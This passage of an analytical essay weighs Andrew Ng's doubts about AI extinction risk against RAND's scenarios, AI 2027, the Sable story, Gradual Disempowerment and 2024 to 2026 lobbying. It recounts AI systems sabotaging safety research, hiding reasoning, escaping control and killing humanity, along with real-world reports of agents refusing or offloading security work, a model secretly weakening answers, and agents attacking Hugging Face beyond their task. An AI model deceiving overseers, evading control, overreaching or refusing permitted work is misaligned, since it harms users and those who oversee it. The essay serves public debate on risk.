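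Ng had told the senators that killing every human would probably require making the Earth uninhabitable. RAND's third case does this without nuclear weapons, using industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer wrote that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the weight of plastic made in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth for humans to live. Ordinary global warming would not be enough, because people could move as far as the poles.

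The team called this route "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of their hypothesis. They were also unsure what AI would contribute, since the danger comes from the gases and people already know how to make them.

An AI might help by keeping the plot secret. It would have to run a large chemical industry for years while hiding the purpose, the factories and any effect on the air. This is probably the least plausible part of the case. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that somebody was making CFC-11, a banned chemical, after measuring about 13,000 extra tons of it entering the air each year. Stockpiling 300 million tons over 30 years would require producing 10 million tons a year, and a 1% leak would be nearly eight times as large as the one those scientists noticed. Detecting the leak would not stop the plot, but people would have years to look for the source.

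### The four abilities an AI would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause extinction in any of these ways only if it had the goal of killing everyone, controlled physical systems such as chemical plants or weapons, persuaded people to help while keeping them from finding out why, and kept working after the people who maintained it had died.

Vermeer thought somebody could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The team also noted that an attacker could combine methods. A pathogen might not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then destroyed the towns where the survivors lived, and a tiny population might not survive the next natural disaster.

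Both sides can find support in the report. Vermeer wrote that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, which counts against one of the two examples in Ng's Halloween letter, that an AI might wipe us out without noticing. However, developers could still accidentally create an AI with a lethal goal, the main worry for Bengio and others. RAND's team didn't study how likely that was. They assumed an AI that already had the goal of killing everyone, so they said little about how people might lose control of it.

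### Taking control before killing anyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argued that this starting point misled RAND. Conquerors seldom take over a country by killing everybody in it. In May 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one for every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that has gained control in this way can take as long as it likes to kill everyone else, and can order some people to make weapons or kill others. The relevant question is therefore how hard it is to take over, which may be much easier than killing eight billion people who are fighting back.

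This objection is serious because all the difficulties RAND found, such as hiding a chemical industry or reaching isolated islands, are difficulties for an attacker who does not yet rule the world. The Observatory also asked why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods the team had thought of.

But the Dutch surrendered because they expected most of their people to live. People who knew that an AI meant to kill them all would have no reason to give in, so the AI would have to hide its intentions until resistance was hopeless. The Observatory suggested that an AI might manipulate the media or hire people, but admitted that this was speculative. Its argument made takeover, rather than extinction, the hard part of the problem, but it didn't describe a takeover in any detail. A group of forecasters had described one in detail two months earlier.

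### The takeover in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month account of how superhuman AI might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a top-ranked forecaster. They complained that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague," the words Ng had used about the arguments for extinction. They also wrote that very few people had tried to describe a plausible path through the development of superintelligence, which lends some support to Ng's complaint.

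*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses AI to speed up its AI research. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a system that is better at this research than any human. OpenBrain has trained Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks, and has rewarded honesty only where someone could check it. Agent-4 therefore sees the company's rules as annoying constraints, much as an executive might see regulations.

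The company finds out when an older system, Agent-3, discovers that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when noise is added to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Somebody leaks a memo about this to the press. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using it.

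Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 and not to the company. Agent-5 gives politicians and generals excellent advice, and they gradually let it run more things. It warns the American military about Chinese weapons, while China's AI gives a similar warning in Beijing. By the end of 2028, special economic zones are producing a million robots a month. The following year, the two countries agree to replace their systems with a jointly designed one called Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve everybody, but the old systems have designed it to serve themselves.

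"AI 2027" includes an ending in which an AI called Consensus-1 kills everyone in mid-2030 because people are in the way of its factories. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed and then kill most people within hours. Drones find and kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

By this point the AI has everything on RAND's list: a reason to kill people, an industry of its own, the trust of governments, and robots to maintain the power stations. With these it can easily cause the extinction at the end of the story, so the story's plausibility depends on how the AI got them.

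The story also answers Ng's second step, in which he relied on other AI systems to stop a rogue one or raise the alarm, and treated an alarm as almost equivalent to a rescue. Agent-3 raises the alarm, but people afraid of losing a race ignore it. China's AI later works out what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it.

### How fast the robots come

The weakest step is probably the speed of the robot build-up. The human economy doubles about every 20 years, which means it grows by about 40% in a decade. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought a fully automated economy run by superintelligent systems might start out doubling about once a year, and faster later. Even at the starting rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in a decade.

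They pointed out that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory assembles parts made by hundreds of other factories from mined metal, and cars can't build factories. The whole chain of suppliers would have to reproduce itself. They also cited how quickly countries turned car factories into aircraft factories in the Second World War, but this is better evidence that an economy can quickly change what it makes than that it can double every year.

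They acknowledged much of this uncertainty. They warned that their forecasts became far less reliable after 2026, and that getting from AI that does the work of a research engineer to AI that beats everyone at everything, which takes a year in the story, could plausibly take up to five times as long. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, while their median estimates had been somewhat later. A delay would not make the argument wrong, but it would give people longer to react, and the committee in the story votes as it does because it thinks it has only two months.

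Narayanan and Kapoor made the broadest case for a slower future in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay also published in April 2025. They argued that after a capable system is invented, companies and governments take years or decades to reorganize their work around it. They expected people to be especially slow to hand over decisions where mistakes are dangerous, because a system would first have to work reliably on less important ones.

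*AI 2027* answers that last point, since Agent-5 does prove itself, performing superbly for years because it is waiting. Testing a system on small decisions cannot reveal a plan to behave well until the stakes are high. Narayanan and Kapoor regarded such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on, whereas in the story the engineers run out of time. The two groups disagree less about what a deceptive superhuman system could do than about how soon anybody will build one. They later published a joint article on their points of agreement, including that AI systems should not control critical systems.

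### Defense against the bioweapon

*AI 2027* describes the killing in only a few sentences. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that "bio doom is far from the slam-dunk" that the story makes it. If technology advances enough in a few years to make such biological weapons possible, it should also give people much better defenses than today's, and the essay considers what happens when both sides have AI superpowers. By 2030, for example, every large building might filter its air and constantly test it for new viruses.

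This objection would be strong if the defenders had AI systems. In the story they don't, because the two leading systems have merged into the one that attacks, and it would presumably have designed the air filters. The underlying disagreement between the critic and Kokotajlo's group is whether anyone still has a powerful and trustworthy AI by then, which was also the central question in LeCun's exchange with Bengio in 2023.

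*AI 2027* had one company well ahead of its competitors. Several American companies were close together at the start of 2026, so the AI Futures Project revisited the scenario in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which gives OpenBrain two competitors only a month behind. More competitors mean more systems that might expose a rogue one, as Ng hoped, but each company has less time to stop and check its own systems.

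### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares told a different story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. In SuperSummary's account of the book, a company called Galvanic has just finished training an advanced reasoning model called Sable. While working on a large set of math problems, Sable begins planning to escape the company's control. It eventually copies itself onto other computers, acquires money and human helpers, and causes a global pandemic.

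The pandemic comes in several waves and leaves many people alive, because Sable still needs them. The survivors depend on AI to replace the workers they have lost, so they help build the machines that make them unnecessary. They die later, when Sable's expanding industry makes the planet unlivable. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid RAND's problem of who would keep the infrastructure running by having people do it until machines can.

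Sable has to do all this without anybody finding out in time, and this part of the story relies most on assumptions in Sable's favor. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written to accompany a video version of the story, notes that Sable has several abilities that the most powerful real models lacked but might plausibly gain within a few years. One is reasoning in raw numbers instead of words.

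Developers can catch some misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes out, but they would lose this check if the reasoning were a stream of numbers. *AI 2027* relies on the same assumption, since neither people nor Agent-3 can follow Agent-4's internal language. In its second ending, the committee decides to slow down. According to AI 2027's *Summary*, the company then switches to a design with readable reasoning, catches the misaligned systems and builds one that obeys its owners. Humanity survives, although a small committee ends up with enormous power.

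Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their argument depends on Sable. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they consider loss of control the default outcome of building superhuman AI, whatever route it takes. Sympathetic readers mostly object to their certainty. *Book Review*, an enthusiastic LessWrong post, suggests adding "probably" before "dies."

Others object to the method. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several critiques, including *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. "Unfalsifiable" is a fair complaint about a theory that confidently predicts the end but makes few predictions about what we should see before then. The complaint applies less to Kokotajlo and colleagues, because they attached dates and quantities to their story and invited people to check them.

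### Losing power without an attack

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, proposed a route that doesn't require an AI to escape, plot in secret or suddenly become more capable. They argued that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. Even a government that does not care about its citizens has to keep enough of them fed and educated to do their jobs. People have always had this protection, so they hardly notice it.

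AI could gradually remove the need for people in work and decision-making, through a series of choices that are each reasonable. A company that has people check every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide in seconds. Employers must pay human workers a minimum wage and follow safety rules, while few such rules apply to software. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and more reason to buy AI.

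Workers receive about 60% of America's national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If wages dwindle, people lose most of their influence as customers, and they can no longer threaten to strike. They could turn to the government for protection, but the government would get its taxes from AI companies, and those companies would use their money to shape laws and public opinion.

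Ng should find much of this familiar from his own letter on the resource curse, although he imagined a small group of people ending up with the power. Kulveit and colleagues added that AI systems themselves might end up with it, because they would make most of the decisions and nobody could follow those decisions closely enough to object.

### From poverty to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues distinguished relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute form, they cannot meet their basic needs, even though the economy is booming.

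A numerical example shows how the first could turn into the second. Suppose that the economy grows a hundredfold and people's share of income falls from 100% to 2%. Their income has then doubled. But if AI companies want the same land and energy that farmers use, food may become 20 times as expensive, and the doubled income would buy only a tenth as much food as before.

Kulveit and colleagues wrote that this "could plausibly lead to human extinction," but the step from hunger to extinction has the least support. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the same scenario into a flowchart, which ends with people unable to afford what they need to survive. But a family that grows its own food on its own land can eat even if it can't afford bread. For that family to die, somebody has to take the land or poison it. A government that no longer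 needs its citizens might allow that, as governments have done before, but then the route involves force or pollution as well as prices.

People might also fight back long before they starved. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticized *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar work for describing a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička pointed out that the feedback in these scenarios always makes things worse. Historically, people have also reacted to what they think is coming, much as customers can ruin a healthy bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Fear of AI could produce mass movements, bans in some countries, or violent conflict before the technology can replace anyone.

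Kulveit and colleagues had expected the question of why nobody would stop it, and replied that losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend the others. This is convincing about the late stages, when a strike would no longer hurt anybody, but much less so about the early ones, when employers still need workers and politicians still need votes. Workers in the past won shorter hours and safer factories while they had that kind of power. The outcome depends on whether enough people see the danger before they lose the means to act on it, and Jedlička gives good reasons to think that many will. But he doesn't predict a good outcome, since the conflict could itself be a disaster.

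### Detail and probability

A skeptic can dismiss a vague answer to Ng's request as an evasion and a detailed one as far-fetched. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true, just as each added step lowered Carlsmith's estimate. A story with 20 independent details, each 80% likely to be right, has only about a 1% chance of being entirely right.

In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that their story about Sable was not a prediction and that the future could go many other ways. They warned readers not to fixate on one version, since each choice in a story can seem plausible and the choices soon add up. Kokotajlo and colleagues compared their task to predicting the chess moves of a much better player, but decided that a story that only said the AI would find a way to win would lose much of its value. They did about 25 role-playing exercises,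 got feedback from more than 100 people, and found that having to be specific gave them a better sense of what could happen.

A detailed story is a poor forecast, but it can show that a route exists. Suppose a fire inspector tells a warehouse owner the building is dangerous, and the owner asks how a fire would start. The inspector describes a worn cable that overheats behind a stack of cardboard on a Sunday night. That exact fire is very unlikely, but the owner would be foolish to take comfort in this, because the building has many other cables. He would have a better reason to relax if the inspector could not think of any way for a fire to start, or if every fire the inspector listed needed gasoline and the warehouse had none.

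A skeptic therefore has to find a step that every route needs, not just show that one detail of *AI 2027* is unlikely. One good candidate is machines that can maintain themselves without people, which all of these routes eventually need. RAND's team listed this as a requirement, huge robot industries grow up before everyone dies in the two stories, and people in *Gradual Disempowerment* lose their protection only once nobody needs their work. Richards and colleagues had identified the same condition in 2023. If factories, mines and power stations keep depending on people for many decades, all these routes are much further off than their authors fear, however clever the software becomes. This dependence is specific enough to argue about, and people can track how quickly it is changing.

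A written route also helps people who doubt that anyone will follow it, because it shows where they could block it. Vermeer opposed halting AI development because he thought people would give up too much to avoid a very uncertain danger. But he recommended reducing the number of nuclear weapons, limiting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for new diseases, all of which would be worth doing even if Ng is right about AI.

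## 2024 to 2026: Ng's later position and the lobbying record

By the time these longer routes appeared, Ng had stopped asking people to explain the danger to him. From 2024 he mostly argued about laws, relying heavily on his October 2023 explanation that large companies spread the fear to burden their competitors. That explanation is easier to check now because legislators have proposed specific rules and companies have had to take sides.

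### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. In its final form, the bill applied mainly to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. It required their developers to publish a safety plan, be able to shut down the copies they controlled and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. It also required them to take reasonable care that their models would not cause or enable "critical harm," such as mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage.

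Ng campaigned against the bill, arguing that it regulated the technology instead of its applications. He had made the same argument to the US Senate, using electric motors as an example. He also thought that no developer of a general-purpose model can ensure that no user will ever do $500 million of damage with it, and that developers would stop releasing open models to avoid liability.

He had a point about open models. The developer's duty also covered modified copies, unless the modification cost more than $10 million. As Bengio had told the senators, strangers can cheaply remove a model's safety protections, so a developer could have remained answerable for what those copies did. Reasonable care is much less than a guarantee, but no court had decided what it requires of someone who gives a model away.

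Another of Ng's objections applies less well to SB 1047. Jaokar's *Regulatory Capture* quotes him arguing against thresholds based on computation alone: "Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch." As computing gets cheaper, small companies will reach a threshold that only the largest companies can reach today. But SB 1047 also had the $100 million condition. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million now will cost $25 million in four years. A startup could then afford the run, and a rule based only on computation would apply to it, but SB 1047 would not.

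Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, which is close to Ng's view. He also said that smaller models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones, which is an argument for covering more developers.

### Who wanted the bill

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the most prominent bill to come out of fears about AI. If large companies were stoking those fears to get burdensome laws, the bill was a good opportunity for them. OpenAI argued that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California and that Congress should make such rules instead. A year before their companies opposed the bill, LeCun had accused Altman and Hassabis by name of using these fears to lobby.

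Anthropic took a position in between. It asked for changes in July 2024, and after Wiener made many of them, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. At Anthropic's suggestion, Wiener had limited the state's power to sue a company over poor safety practices before any harm occurred. A company trying to burden its competitors with legal risk would be unlikely to request a change that eased the bill's demands on everyone it covered, though Anthropic was also protecting itself.

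Musk supported the bill, although his company xAI would probably have had to comply with it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell also supported it. Its opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator, who spoke for the small companies that Ng was worried about.

So the largest companies did not behave as Ng's claim predicts. They could still have been stoking fear in general while opposing this bill, perhaps because they hoped for a federal law that suited them better, but anyone who argues this has to say which law the companies wanted.

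### "The Psychology of AI Doom"

A month after the veto, Ng wrote about motives again in his 2024 Halloween letter, *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He repeated that companies training large models had pushed for rules that would burden their competitors, and added incentives he had not listed in 2023. He wrote that an entrepreneur can attract investors by hinting that his technology might destroy the world, because technology that powerful sounds valuable. He added that a company can present its product as the safe alternative to everyone else's, and that someone who campaigns for a safety law may plan to sell compliance services once it passes.

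Ng's example of the last was a "concerning conflict of interest" involving a prominent backer of SB 1047. He did not name the person, but he probably meant Dan Hendrycks. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had co-sponsored the bill, and Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests and secures AI systems. After critics raised the conflict that summer, Hendrycks said he would give up his stake and challenged venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same.

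Ng also offered an explanation for alarm about AI that doesn't involve money. He had seen people begin with mild warnings, receive praise or attention for them, and become more alarmist. After a few such steps, he said, people feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. This may well describe some people, but it is a poor explanation of why Hinton and Bengio started to worry, since they had to contradict what they had believed for most of their careers. And if the wish to be consistent distorts people's judgment, it should also affect Ng, who has publicly dismissed the danger since 2015.

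Near the end of the letter, Ng conceded that any specific person's motives are "hard to guess." He wrote that he therefore usually argued about what a policy would do, for example to open source, and did not speculate about why people supported it. This is a good rule, though his list may still help readers decide how far to trust a company's description of its own product. He also declared his own bias as a strong supporter of open source.

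### The "anti-AI coalition"

In July 2025, Ng told his readers he was disappointed that Congress had left a proposed moratorium on state AI laws out of a budget bill. He had come to see the states as the main threat. At a summit of corporate investors, he said that regulation did more harm than good, because a handful of companies had spent billions on large models and were "scared of having to compete with open source software." Global Venturing reported that the lobbyists he had in mind cited dangers ranging from bioweapons to Chinese models.

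The moratorium complicates his account. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times that June, but OpenAI, one of the largest closed-model companies, wanted much the same thing as Ng. It had asked the White House in March to protect companies from a patchwork of state laws.

In late March 2026, Ng broadened his criticism in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He wrote that an "anti-AI coalition" was looking for any argument that would slow AI down. He cited as evidence a large study in which a British group had tested alarming messages on the public. Warnings of extinction had largely failed. Messages about AI in warfare and environmental damage worked better, and messages about job losses and harm to children also motivated people to act. Ng wrote that doomsayers had pushed the extinction argument a couple of years earlier and that "our community beat it back."

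An organization that changes its message to suit the polls deserves some suspicion, since it may not care much whether the message is true. But campaigners for nearly every cause test their messages, and that includes honest campaigners. Ng himself found AI-enabled warfare alarming and called job losses tragic, so the coalition's new messages overlapped with his concerns. People may also reject a warning of extinction because it sounds absurd or is too unpleasant to think about, and neither reason is evidence about the risk.

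Ng said he respected the honesty of anyone sincerely worried about extinction. He criticized lobbyists, politicians and companies, and compared their work to a campaign by oil companies to create fear of nuclear energy. In his view, that fear held back nuclear power and led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. He is right that blocking a technology can kill people too, but the oil companies were attacking someone else's product, while Amodei and Altman were warning people about the kind of product they sell. That is odd unless they believe the warning or expect it to hurt their competitors more than themselves.

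In the same letter, Ng supported a White House proposal for federal rules that would override state laws limiting AI development. States would keep control of zoning, consumer protection and their own use of AI.

### A risk that Ng accepted

Anthropic's Mythos model made it much harder to dismiss every warning from a large company. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, a letter from later in 2026, Ng acknowledged that the model was a significant advance in automatically finding security flaws in software. He expected defenders to benefit in the long run, because they can repair flaws once they know about them. But until they repair them, attackers with the same tools could exploit systems that nobody has had the resources to check, which he called "a legitimate risk."

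The White House responded to it with an executive order that increased cyber defense efforts and let AI companies voluntarily share their models with the government. Ng called the order a close call but a reasonable compromise. He still worried about what lobbyists would do next, since they now had a real danger to point to, and wrote that no regulation is often better than too much. His example was hair braiding. Many US states require hundreds of hours of training to braid hair for money, although a careless braider is unlikely to do anything worse than pass on lice or an infection.

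The example works because everyone knows roughly how much harm hair braiding can do, such as spreading lice. People who want AI rules think the worst outcome from AI is vastly worse, so the comparison cannot persuade them unless they already agree with Ng about the danger.

Ng's acceptance of the cyber risk matters more for the capture claim. Anthropic had as strong a commercial reason as any company to call its model dangerously powerful, yet Ng agreed that the danger was real, so he accepted that at least one commercially useful warning was true.

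That June, Anthropic also gave Ng one of his best pieces of evidence when it released Claude Fable 5 and restricted its use for building competing language models, partly on safety grounds. According to Ng, the company at first secretly weakened the model's answers for users it detected doing such research. After a backlash, it agreed to tell those users but kept the restriction. Anthropic was using a safety argument directly against possible competitors, without needing a law. It may have believed the argument, but a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would have done much the same.

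The government then required an export license before any foreign national, including those Anthropic employed, could use Mythos or Fable, and the company cut off Fable for everyone for a time. Ng thought the controls were a mistake, but he also thought companies that market their products through fear should expect governments to believe them. If Anthropic was using fear to obtain favorable rules, it had badly misjudged the result, because the controls hurt the company.

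### Open models after the Hugging Face attack

Ng drew a lesson about open source from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, written while the details were still emerging, he wrote that Hugging Face had asked a commercial language model to analyze the attack records, but the model refused on safety grounds. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open model, on its own computers, which also avoided sending passwords or other sensitive data to another company.

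About a week later, he described a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. His team had asked agents running on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for security flaws in OpenWorker, an open-source program Ng had helped create. One stopped early and the other tried to hand the job to a less capable model. The team finished the review with the open models GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3.

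Both stories support Ng's long-standing claim that restrictions on models can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Others drew the same lesson. According to Platformer, more than 40 companies and other organizations joined an alliance that Nvidia launched to develop open security tools, partly out of frustration at what had happened to Hugging Face. But a model that never refuses defenders won't refuse attackers either. Ng's examples show that refusals can do harm but leave out the harm they prevent, so we can't use them to judge which is greater.

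He said much less about why the attack had happened. He wrote that users of a closed model had "unintentionally" launched it, and compared making AI safe to making a hammer safe, since whether a hammer helps or harms depends mostly on its user. This is hard to reconcile with METR's later finding that the agents knew the attack was outside their task, and with the fact that nobody at OpenAI had directed them at Hugging Face.

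In the first of these letters, Ng also claimed that "a meaningful fraction" of AI safety work was now meant to stoke fear to achieve regulatory capture, and that the makers of closed models were dramatically increasing their lobbying against open ones. He named no company or bill. At the end of July, Jensen Huang of Nvidia led an open letter to Washington in defense of open models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier AI lab that declined to sign it. Willison (2026) noted that the letter even defended distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation is one of the main ways that cheaper models catch up with expensive ones.

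If closed-model companies shared a plan to suppress open models, most of them would likely have avoided signing this letter, although signing takes little effort and a company can still lobby differently in private. The record fits Ng's claim far better for Anthropic than for its competitors, but Anthropic published its own statement on open models three days later and had warned about misuse for years.

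The letter's supporters had interests too. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, so more such models mean more customers. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides had made the debate shallow. Ng lists incentives only for people who raise alarms, but people who reassure the public may also be paid to do so.

Ng expanded on this charge in a long video interview that summer. According to The AI Wire's summary, *Andrew Ng: Big AI labs are fear-mongering to shape regulation* (2026), he said that a handful of large labs had been "very loud voices of fear-mongering." He argued that rich companies can afford the expense of regulation more easily than newcomers, and said that comparing AI to nuclear weapons had no basis in fact. He still thought AGI had not arrived, since no system could write a PhD thesis or learn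 to drive in an unfamiliar place after a few minutes of practice.

### OpenAI's positions since 2022

People most often cite OpenAI in support of the capture claim, because Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. He said at the same hearing that the rules should not stop small companies, researchers or open-source developers. He may have sincerely wanted to exempt them, or he may have said this to make the plan more appealing.

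OpenAI took a different position in Europe. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. In a 2022 paper for European officials, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. If lawmakers agreed, more of the duties would fall on the companies that used a model for those purposes and fewer on the company that built it. To reduce its own obligations, OpenAI was privately making almost exactly Ng's distinction between a technology and its applications.

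OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In March 2025, it asked the US government to consider banning models produced in China, naming DeepSeek, whose free models compete with OpenAI's. That request closely fits Ng's charge, though the stated reason was national security, not extinction. In May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead, two years after he had proposed licenses. OpenAI released open models in August 2025.

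Over these years OpenAI often supported regulation in general but resisted most of the specific rules that would have bound it. This looks more like ordinary corporate lobbying, by a company that wants to appear responsible and avoid expensive obligations, than an attempt to crush competitors with strict rules. A company attempting that would have supported some strict rules when it had the chance. The lobbying doesn't show what Altman believes about extinction, since he might fear it and still think California's bill was a bad way to prevent it.

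### Money in elections

By 2026 the industry was spending large sums on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates who favor light regulation, began in August 2025. The Digital Speaker's *The AI's Rulebook Is Up for Sale* put the committee's funds at $125 million and named Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman as backers. One of the committee's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Meta set up its own political committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

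Leading the Future alone had about six times as much as Anthropic gave. If the industry as a whole wanted to frighten politicians into regulating AI, most of its money was not going toward that goal. The Digital Speaker nevertheless called Anthropic's donation "regulatory capture in motion," arguing that companies known for safety can write in requirements that smaller competitors can't afford. The donation is consistent with that description, but also with Amodei believing his own warnings and wanting to elect people who shared them.

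Ng's account of regulatory capture also leaves out that weak rules can benefit the firms they govern as much as strict ones can. Companies that spend $125 million to elect friendly legislators may be pursuing capture by trying to prevent regulation.

### Who has to comply

The capture claim also predicts that the laws that result from lobbying will burden newcomers more than established companies. Legislators have mostly avoided this. California passed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047, in September 2025 with Anthropic's endorsement. The law requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies that train very large models and, with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 also uses a $500 million threshold.

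A startup with $10 million in revenue would have to grow fiftyfold to reach that threshold, whereas OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic are far above it. The $5 million compliance bill in the earlier example would be at most about 1% of sales for a company with $500 million in revenue. The companies that supported such laws were therefore volunteering to pay costs their small competitors would avoid.

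The thresholds also resemble Ng's 2023 proposal to the Senate that requirements on companies grow with the number of people they reach. Revenue only roughly tracks reach, and a revenue threshold misses a developer that gives a popular model away. That gap favors open source, but the thresholds share a weakness with Ng's proposal, because a small developer's model can also be dangerous.

The laws as written do roughly the opposite of what Ng warned about, though their thresholds don't rule out future problems. Legislators could lower the thresholds, and Ng predicted that reporting requirements would grow more burdensome with time. A company just below $500 million might also hesitate to grow, or might look for a larger buyer.

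Some critics think Anthropic has asked for too little. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argued that if powerful AI is a year or two away, as Amodei estimates, it makes little sense to start with disclosure and write binding rules later. SB 53 took until September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Amodei defended his approach by saying that premature rules can turn into "safety theater." His caution is hard to explain as an attempt to burden competitors with paperwork, but it also fits poorly with the urgency of his warnings.

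### The calls to slow down

In 2026, several companies went beyond asking for rules and said AI development might have to slow down. On 4 June, Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors, and called on leading laboratories to slow or temporarily pause their most advanced work. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

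In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as later saying he believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

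On 12 September, Amodei proposed that outside safety reviewers work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their safety standards, and that governments eventually reach a global agreement. Altman and Musk agreed with him, and Hassabis did too, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

Ng told Bloomberg TV on 17 September that he was "quite dismayed" by the previous two weeks and that the warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science." Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'* quotes him as saying that a "wave of PR has kicked up again, for probably similar purposes," meaning publicity and influence over regulation. He accepted that AI brings real risks, including to cybersecurity, and wanted companies to treat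 them as engineering problems and improve their testing and safeguards.

Other influential people took positions similar to Ng's. Steve Eisman, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, said that AI companies had no lasting advantage over their competitors and were trying to "manufacture a crisis" that would produce regulation. Vice President JD Vance found it strange that so many AI companies were begging for rules, and compared this to a Trojan horse. Huang and Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reported President Trump's view that whoever wins with AI wins.

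A slowdown could be profitable for AI companies, as Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, explained in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*. Most business customers don't use the newest models, so AI companies could save billions on training and keep selling what they have, which would please investors before a share sale. A slowdown might also bring rules against the cheaper open and Chinese models that undercut their prices.

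Whether the leading companies would gain from a slowdown depends on who has to slow down. A company six months ahead of its nearest competitor would lose its whole lead if it paused alone for six months, but would keep the lead and save money if everyone paused. So a selfish company should want a slowdown that binds everyone. Amodei's plan fits that aim because it includes a global agreement and, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes, strict limits on exports of AI chips.

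But someone who sincerely fears the technology should want the same thing, because if only one company paused, another would do the dangerous work instead. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its competitors, so none wants to go first even if all of them think a slowdown would make AI safer. We therefore can't tell from the call for a general slowdown which reading is right.

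A company's voluntary sacrifices are more informative. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and run more safety tests, which was expensive and did not restrain its competitors. Rodriguez also reports that outside testers then said they could not tell whether the resulting model, GPT-6 Astra, was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. The pause counts against the idea that OpenAI's fears are only for show, but the release suggests they don't always outweigh its commercial interests.

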